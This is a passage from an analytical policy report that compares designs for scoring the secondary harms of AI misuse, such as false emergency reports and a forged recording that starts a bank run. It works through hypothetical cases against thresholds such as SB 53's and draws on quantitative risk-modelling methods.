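Suppose there is a 50% chance that news outlets repeat the report and, independently, an 80% chance of a convincing denial. The expected number of visits is 5,100. If the chance of a convincing denial falls to 40%, the expected number rises to 10,800, so the expected harm more than doubles even though the model has not changed.

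This is a simple version of a Bayesian network, which links uncertain factors and shows how probable each one is, given the factors it depends on. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to set thresholds, and updating the probabilities as evidence arrives. Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing also works only if the reader responds, so it is a useful precedent for estimating harm that depends on reactions. Researchers would need comparable evidence on how people respond to false emergency reports, and there is much less of it.

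Supporters of narrow thresholds have a good argument, because this harm depends partly on how news outlets and authorities respond. A developer could reasonably object if its model were rated a severe risk because a water authority had a slow press office. But developers know that some press offices are slow, and an attacker can choose a city where the authority is already unpopular. It seems fair to assess a model against a plausible range of responses, but not by the worst response that later happens.

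Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could predict particular reactions. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research institute, criticizes the framework as unclear about whether amplification means louder coverage or a real increase in risk. A person who develops a disabling anxiety disorder after exaggerated coverage is really ill, even though an assessor might want to discount reactions to coverage that is merely loud. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, likewise treats social and economic impacts as substantial even when experts consider the event itself minor.

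### One incident or many

SB 53 counts casualties and losses only if they arise from a single incident. Without this rule, almost any very popular product could eventually count as a catastrophe. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and each year its mistakes contribute to the death of one user in five million. That is 100 deaths a year, twice SB 53's threshold, although the risk to each user is far lower than the risk from driving. A single incident is also easier to investigate than thousands of unrelated ones.

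Google DeepMind has gone further in a separate safety paper, which the external reviewers quote. For the purposes of that paper, "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm", and society is left to decide which harms count as severe between regular harms and the destruction of humanity. Oddly, under this definition a harm could stop being severe by becoming common.

Kasirzadeh makes the main objection to looking only at sudden events. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI abruptly causes humanity's extinction or permanent decline, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

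Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have weakened trust and economies for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who already believe false stories about one another refuse to cooperate. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A single-incident rule would cover the cyberattack, which is catastrophic by any standard, but not the years of smaller harms that left society unable to recover from it. A developer whose model had contributed only to the earlier distrust might never have reached a threshold.

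The scenario shows how such harms could interact, but not that this is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it helps people identify what to monitor, though she admits that the monitoring systems need significant development. Her reply works better for research than for law, because a company can't comply with a limit on its share of ten years of public distrust if nobody can measure that share.

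Kasirzadeh recommends monitoring slow harms through a network of bodies that each watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't propose adding these harms to a company's severity threshold. For decisive risks, she prefers centralised control of advanced AI. For risks that build up over time, the CLTC would have researchers and civil society evaluate severity, governments set acceptable levels, and developers keep their models within them. Someone would still have to turn a national limit into a limit for one company's model, which is difficult when several companies' models contribute to the same harm.

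A threshold could also count more than one incident without counting everything. California's July 2025 bill covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", and similar wording could cover a year of false reports by one group. Investigators would have a single perpetrator to trace, and unrelated mistakes by millions of users wouldn't be added together. This wording would still not count thousands of unconnected people each posting one false report, even if together they did more damage to public trust than the group did.

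## How could secondary harms be scored without making every model a persuasion risk?

The easiest way to measure people's reactions for a threshold is to ask for their opinion before and after they talk to a model and record the change, but nearly every model would then look dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this kind on six leading models, in which a significant shift in opinion counted as successful persuasion. The models succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of cases. If all six models cross a threshold, a developer can't use it to decide which of them needs more safeguards.

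There are at least four better designs. Assessors could add all losses into one total, or keep separate scales and treat an outcome as severe if it is high enough on any of them. They could also count secondary harm only up to a fixed multiple of the direct harm, or score it on its own scale and only when an incident meets certain conditions.

### Three cases to test them on

The invented attack on a city's water system is the main test. In variant A the model broke into the plant, so assume that there would have been no attack without it and that it accounts for every loss. In variant B the model only wrote the false reports of poisoning. Assume that three-quarters of the secondary harm would have happened anyway. The model then added:

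- 500 lasting mental disorders
- $0.75 billion of lost output
- 7,500 hospital visits
- five points of the 20-point fall in trust

It added no direct harm.

Another case is a lawful election campaign in which a party uses a model to write honest leaflets and speeches, which it publishes under its own name. As a result, 200,000 of the country's 10 million voters switch to the party, raising its share by two points.

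The last case is a bank run. Someone uses a model to forge a recording in which a regulator says that a healthy bank is about to fail. Two million people hear it and 30% believe it. A quarter of those who believe it have accounts at the bank, and these 150,000 customers withdraw an average of $40,000 each, or $6 billion in total. The bank stops lending for six months, and firms that relied on its loans lose $1.8 billion of output. No one is hurt and no property is destroyed. We assume that such a convincing forgery was very unlikely without the model, so we attribute the whole loss to the model.

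All these figures are hypothetical. Every design below uses $1 billion, the figure in SB 53, as its threshold for financial loss, so any difference in the results comes from the design.

### One total in money or healthy years

A single total puts every loss into the same unit:

Total harm = (healthy life-years lost × value of a healthy life-year) + property destroyed + output lost

A healthy life-year is one year lived in full health. When someone dies, the loss is the number of healthy life-years they would otherwise have had. Each year of illness counts as the loss of a fraction of a healthy life-year. This fraction, called the disability weight, runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

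We assume that each death loses 40 healthy years and each serious injury loses one. We give a lasting mental disorder a weight of 0.2 for two years, or 0.4 of a healthy year, and a hospital visit a weight of 0.1 for one day. These figures are only assumptions. Public-health researchers derive real weights by asking people to compare states of health. If we again value a death at $10 million, a healthy year is worth $250,000.

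| Loss | Healthy years, variant A | Money, variant A | Healthy years, variant B | Money, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 160 | $40 million | 0 | 0 |
| Serious injuries | 20 | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Property | | $200 million | | 0 |
| Mental disorders | 800 | $200 million | 200 | $50 million |
| Hospital visits | 8 | $2 million | 2 | $0.5 million |
| Lost output | | $3,000 million | | $750 million |
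| Total | 988 | $3,447 million | 202 | About $800 million |

Variant A is severe by this measure and variant B isn't.

In variant B, the 500 disorders that the model added account for 200 lost healthy years, while the attack's four deaths account for 160. So mental harm can exceed the harm from the deaths even when three-quarters of the mental harm is excluded. The 30,000 hospital visits involve by far the most people but account for only about eight lost healthy years.

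There is a published precedent for pricing harm in this way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, estimated the economic cost of scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They found 40 such scenarios in 130 works and could put a price on 12, including one about manipulation and one about economic disruption. They converted each price to a scale from 0 to 100:

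Severity = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log($550 trillion)

Variant A scores 65 on this scale and variant B scores 60. Stix and colleagues also draw a line at $1.4 billion, or 62 points, the American government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Variant A costs more than four times as much as variant B but scores less than five points higher. Such a compressed scale is convenient for a chart that runs up to human extinction, but it would be a poor basis for a threshold, since a small error in the score would be a large error in dollars.

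The main weakness of a single monetary total is that assessors will tend to leave out harms they can't price. Some of the 28 scenarios without a price were too vague for anyone to estimate. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money may be an imperfect measure. They suggest scoring the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1, or measuring wellbeing, but think either would need much more research.

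A single total also forces people to state how much money is as bad as a death. Existing thresholds imply an amount without stating it. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion implies $20 million per casualty, and OpenAI's minimum of roughly 2,000 casualties or $200 billion implies $100 million. Neither figure is explained, and a legislator who had to choose one openly might choose differently.

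The bank run scores $1.8 billion, which makes it severe in monetary terms. It scores zero in healthy years of life lost, so a threshold that uses only that measure would miss it.

The lawful campaign scores zero unless the assessor puts a dollar value on the election result. Suppose the winning party raises a tariff that costs the economy $5 billion. An assessor who attributed that loss to the model would rate an honest leaflet as more harmful than the water attack. To prevent this, the rules would have to exclude losses caused by the decisions of a lawfully elected government.

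### Separate scales

With separate scales, nobody has to convert deaths into dollars:

Score = the highest value of (harm the model added ÷ threshold) on any scale

An outcome is severe if the score is 1 or more. SB 53 already works this way with two scales, and the US schema for cyber incidents uses several. The table adds illustrative scales for mental illness and for trust and elections.

| Scale | Threshold | Water, variant A | Water, variant B | Lawful campaign | Bank run |
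|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or seriously injured | 50 people | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting mental disorders | 1,000 people | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Property and output | $1 billion | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Trust and elections | 10 points of trust for a year, or one point of the vote | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Highest score | | 3.2 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The lawful campaign is severe on these scales, and more so than the bank run. A legislator worried about foreign interference could easily add a scale for votes, and it would then apply to every party that used a model to write well. Most leading models write persuasively, so most of them would be classified as severe risks.

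Deleting that scale would fix the problem for lawful campaigns, but a forged recording that swung an election would also score zero. Choosing a higher number wouldn't help much either, because a tenth of a point can decide a close election, while five points may make no difference in a landslide.

Harms scored on separate scales also aren't added together. In variant B the model reaches half of the mental disorder threshold, three-quarters of the financial threshold and half of the trust threshold, and the outcome still isn't severe. A model that reached 0.9 on every scale wouldn't count as severe either, although most people would probably think it worse than one that reached 1.0 on one scale and zero on the rest.

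### A capped multiplier

A designer who doesn't trust estimates of secondary harm could limit how much they affect the score. This design is an illustration. The most similar official method is the American distress formula, which multiplies a count of direct harm by a factor for the type of event.

Score = direct harm the model caused + the smaller of (secondary harm it added) and (cap × direct harm from the whole event)

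The water attack causes $245 million in direct harm. Capping the ratio of secondary to direct harm at 2 limits secondary harm to $490 million. Variant A then scores $735 million, below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, although the attack cost $3.4 billion. Variant B scores $490 million. The cap would have to be at least 3.1 for variant A to reach the threshold, and there is no good way to choose between 2 and 3.1 because estimates of the ratio vary so much.

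A cap on secondary harm means assessors don't need a precise estimate. Once the harm exceeds the cap, the score is the same whether lost output was $1 billion or $10 billion. The cap also makes it harder for an assessor with an agenda to push a score up.

The lawful campaign scores zero because there is no direct harm to multiply. The bank run also scores zero, even though it cost $1.8 billion and began with a deliberate forgery. Changing the cap wouldn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. An attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, in which nearly all of the damage was lost output, would also score low.

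The same false report can also get very different scores depending on the direct harm of the event it follows. After an accident with a tenth of the direct harm of the water attack, the report could add at most $49 million, however many people it frightened.

### A separate scale with entry conditions

The remaining design keeps separate scales for secondary harm but requires an incident to qualify first:

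Score = the highest value of (secondary harm the model added ÷ threshold) on any scale, if all the entry conditions hold; otherwise 0

Direct harm keeps its own threshold. Illustrative entry conditions might be:

1. There was an identifiable event: an attack, an accident, or a specific deceptive act such as a forged recording, an impersonation or a covert network of fake accounts.
2. At least 1,000 people did something they wouldn't otherwise have done. A changed answer in a survey isn't enough.
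3. Even a low estimate of the harm that the model added reaches a tenth of the threshold on some scale.
4. The consequences lasted at least 30 days.

If severity scales measure behaviour and not opinion, a fall in trust is no longer scored by itself. It counts when people act on it, for instance by staying away from vaccination clinics. Changes in voting can still be scored, because voting is behaviour.

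Parts of this design already exist. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation also requires changed behaviour and severe additional harm, but not an identifiable event.

Fact-checkers have tried something similar on real cases. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact of content that was, or might have been, made with AI. They asked whether each claim was substantially false, whether its topic mattered, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the ability and motivation to act. Only 46 of the 112 had substantive potential for harm.

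| Reason the other 66 had little or no potential for harm | Number |
|---|---|
| Too few people believed the claim | 24 |
| The topic was inconsequential | 19 |
| The claim was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| The believers lacked the ability or motivation to act | 6 |

Conditions like these can exclude more than half of the false claims. Professionals had already thought these claims worth checking, so the proportion would probably be higher in a random sample of false claims. However, Full Fact was unequivocal in only 33 cases that AI was involved. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also judged potential harm, which is easier to establish than actual harm. Their list of harms includes changes in political attitudes, which the conditions above would exclude unless people acted on them.

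The harm from the bank run depended heavily on how many people believed the recording. If 3% of the people who heard it had believed it instead of 30%, 15,000 customers would have withdrawn $0.6 billion, and the bank might well have kept lending.

Under the entry conditions above, the bank run qualifies and scores 1.8. The forged recording is the event, 150,000 people moved their money, and firms went without loans for six months. The withdrawals took only days, so the duration has to be that of the consequences, not the reaction.

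Variant A also qualifies, and scores 3.0 for its lost output. Variant B qualifies if trade took at least a month to recover, but scores only 0.75. The developer has to assess and record any harm that qualifies, whether or not it is severe.

The lawful campaign scores zero only because it doesn't meet the requirement for an identifiable event, since nobody deceived anyone. It meets the other requirements because it changed the behaviour of 200,000 people, the model's contribution was large, and the elected government may last four years. If the rule said "any identifiable event", someone could argue that the election itself was one, and the campaign would score 2.0.

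The wording of that condition is therefore the most important part of the design. It should be based on forgery, impersonation and fake accounts, which are easier to establish than whether a message was "manipulative", though not always easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, but that the distinction is contentious in practice. A party that used 10,000 fake accounts to spread true statements would meet the condition, which seems right, but a party that told an ordinary lie under its own name wouldn't, which some people will think is too lenient.

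### How the designs compare

| Design | Water, variant A | Water, variant B | Lawful campaign | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One total, in money | Severe ($3.4 billion) | Not severe ($0.8 billion) | Not severe (0) | Severe ($1.8 billion) |
| Separate scales | Severe (3.2) | Not severe (0.75) | Severe (2.0) | Severe (1.8) |
| Capped multiplier | Not severe ($0.7 billion) | Not severe ($0.5 billion) | Not severe (0) | Not severe (0) |
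| Scale with entry conditions | Severe (3.0) | Not severe (0.75) | Not severe (0) | Severe (1.8) |

The single total and the scale with entry conditions agree on all four. They would differ on a forged recording that swung an election by two points, which would score 2.0 on the scale with entry conditions and zero in money. They would also differ on a company's truthful announcement of bad results that led to $2 billion of lost output, which would be severe in money but wouldn't meet the entry conditions. A single total could avoid the second difference by adopting the same rule about conduct.

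Variant B isn't severe under any design, but that depends heavily on the assumption that three-quarters of the harm would have happened anyway.

| Share that would have happened anyway | One total | Separate scales, with or without entry conditions | Capped multiplier | Healthy years lost to added mental disorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.32 billion | 0.30 | $0.32 billion | 80 |
| 75% | $0.80 billion | 0.75 | $0.49 billion | 200 |
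| Two-thirds | $1.07 billion | 1.00 | $0.49 billion | 267 |
| 50% | $1.60 billion | 1.50 | $0.49 billion | 400 |

If the share is two-thirds, variant B becomes severe under every design except the capped multiplier. Only an exceptionally precise study could distinguish two-thirds from three-quarters. The share also affects the comparison with the four deaths, because the added mental harm exceeds the 160 healthy years lost to those deaths only if less than 80% of that harm would have happened anyway.

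The disability weight matters in a different way.

| Weight for a mental disorder | Healthy years lost to the 500 added disorders | Healthy years lost in variant A | Money total, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 388 | $0.76 billion |
| 0.1 | 100 | 588 | $0.78 billion |
| 0.2 | 200 | 988 | $0.80 billion |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2,188 | $0.88 billion |

The weight can decide the result when harm is measured in healthy years, but it hardly matters when harm is measured in money, because lost output is so much larger than everything else. In healthy years, the added disorders count for more than the four deaths only if the weight is above 0.16. If the threshold were 2,000 healthy years, the equivalent of 50 deaths, variant A would be severe at a weight of 0.5 but not at 0.2. A framework that measured harm in healthy years would therefore have to fix its weights before anybody knew which result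 they would produce.

### Counting each loss once

Any design that adds losses together can count the same loss twice. In the bank run, customers withdrew $6 billion, but they still have the money, so the withdrawals aren't a loss. If the bank had to sell bonds for $0.5 billion less than they were worth, its shareholders would have lost that amount, but the buyers would have gained it. Society as a whole lost only the $1.8 billion of output, but an assessor who added all three figures would report $8.3 billion.

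Illness and lost output overlap too. When a resident with a lasting mental disorder can't work, the $3 billion of lost output already includes her work, so the assessor should add the damage to her health but not her lost wages. Deaths can also be partly double-counted. The $10 million figure reflects how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and some of what they want to protect is their future income. Adding the earnings of the dead would count some of that income twice.

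Some overlaps are too small to matter. Up to 2,000 people may be counted under both hospital visits and mental disorders, but the visits of 2,000 people amount to about half a year of healthy life lost.

Trust is easiest to handle by recording it in points, without a price, and counting money only when people act.

Adding up developers' figures can also give the wrong total. Suppose two developers' models both wrote false reports and 30,000 people went to hospital. If only one of the models had written them, 25,000 people would have gone, and if neither had, 15,000 would have. Each model's marginal contribution is 5,000 visits, which makes 10,000, but together the models added 15,000. If assessors instead charged each developer with every visit to which its model materially contributed, they could count 60,000 visits when there were only 30,000. Marginal contributions are suitable for judging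 one model, but a government that wants the total harm from AI has to estimate it separately instead of adding up the developers' figures.

### What quantitative risk models can estimate

All these designs need an estimate of how much harm a model adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to produce one. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and draw on methods from industries such as nuclear power. For misuse, they estimate:

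Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

One method is to first estimate each factor in the total harm for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The difference between the two totals is the harm the model adds.

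Applied to the bank run, the method might look like this, again with hypothetical figures.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 1 | 4 |
| Probability that an attempt starts a run | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per run | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.09 billion | $0.72 billion |

The model adds $0.63 billion a year. If each group made eight attempts instead of four, it would add $1.35 billion. Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which a test of the model's persuasiveness wouldn't reveal.

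In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the expected yearly economic damage from each. The best AI systems of the time increased the estimate for seven of them. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

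It is unclear how far the method extends to secondary harm. Murray and colleagues designed it to cover harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but they make no claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. An expert could estimate each step of a bank run, but a ten-year decline in trust has no such sequence of steps, and nobody has shown how to fit it into a formula of this kind.

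Manipulation would still be difficult to score. The method relies on benchmarks with tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, and Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks that use another AI system as the judge. Tests of persuasion usually need either human participants or an AI judge, and Akbulut and colleagues found that success in one field didn't predict success in another. Manipulation also has much less history to draw on. In one check, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. It isn't clear that anyone knows enough about false emergency reports to catch such changes.

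This is a problem for developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to model systemic risks, including manipulation, with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Its research agenda, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, covers cyberattacks, weapons and parts of loss of control, but not manipulation.

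### Why a score should be a range

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the cyber models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Secondary harm depends mostly on quantities, such as how many people react and how much they stop spending, so experts would probably disagree about it even more.

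Experts also make predictable mistakes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may overestimate the likelihood of something recent or widely discussed. After a famous bank run, for example, they are likely to overestimate the chance of another.

Murray and colleagues therefore ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges and combines them to show how likely each total is. For quantities, they use a distribution with this average:

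Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert estimates, before the water attack, how much output the false reports in variant B would destroy. Her best guess is $0.75 billion. Her low estimate is $0.2 billion, which is 10% of a total loss of $2 billion. Her high estimate is $3 billion, which is half of a total loss of $6 billion. The average, counting her best guess four times, is ($0.2 billion + 4 × $0.75 billion + $3 billion) ÷ 6, or about $1.03 billion.

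The best guess is below the $1 billion threshold, but the average is above it. If the low and high values are firm limits, this distribution gives a 48% chance that the loss exceeds $1 billion. A framework that required only a single number would hide this, and a developer could report either the best guess or the average, whichever it preferred. The rule should specify the test in advance. It could compare the average with the threshold, or it could limit the chance of exceeding the threshold to, say, 10%. Variant B would be far over that 10% limit.

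Even a range may be too narrow. Murray and colleagues note that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme outcomes cause much of the total harm, and they recommend modelling those outcomes separately. Reactions to false reports probably follow this pattern, since most reports frighten almost nobody and a few cause bank runs. Ranges from AI systems simulating experts need extra caution. In the cyber study, the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI, but not necessarily more accurate.

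### Before release and after an incident

Before release, an assessor has to estimate how often people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how others would react. After an incident, the assessor has to estimate how much of the harm the model added. The two scores can differ a great deal for the same model. For the forged recording, the pre-release estimate is an expected $0.63 billion in added harm a year, which is below the threshold. If a bank run then happens, it costs $1.8 billion, which is above the threshold. The run wouldn't show that the first assessment was wrong, because the estimate already included a chance of about one in three that at least one such run would happen each year.

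A framework should base release decisions on expected harm, or on a limit on the probability of harm, and incident reporting on the harm that occurred. If release decisions depended only on the size of the worst plausible event, almost any model that can imitate a voice would count as a severe risk, because someone can always describe a faked voice setting off a bank run large enough to meet the threshold.

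Some evidence also arrives only after the water attack, when economists can measure the total lost output. Suppose they settle on $3 billion. The share caused by the false reports is still uncertain, and if it lies between 10% and 50%, the range is $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion. With the same best guess, the average falls to $0.8 billion. The range still includes the threshold because nobody can observe the same three days in the city without the false reports. Researchers could narrow it by comparing neighbourhoods where many people saw the reports with similar ones where few did.

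An assessor should publish a provisional score soon after the incident and revise it on fixed dates, such as after six months and two years, since many mental disorders won't be diagnosed in the first few weeks. The revised scores can also be used to check estimates made before release, provided those estimates are more specific than "significant" risk. If a developer predicted that its model would make bank runs eight times as frequent and no increase follows, Murray and colleagues would want it to review the estimate.

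Monitoring after release, which OpenAI prefers for manipulation, could supply the formula's figure for attempts. Someone else, such as a bank or a hospital, would have to report how many people acted on what the model wrote. OpenAI could then use both figures to make an estimate for its next model.
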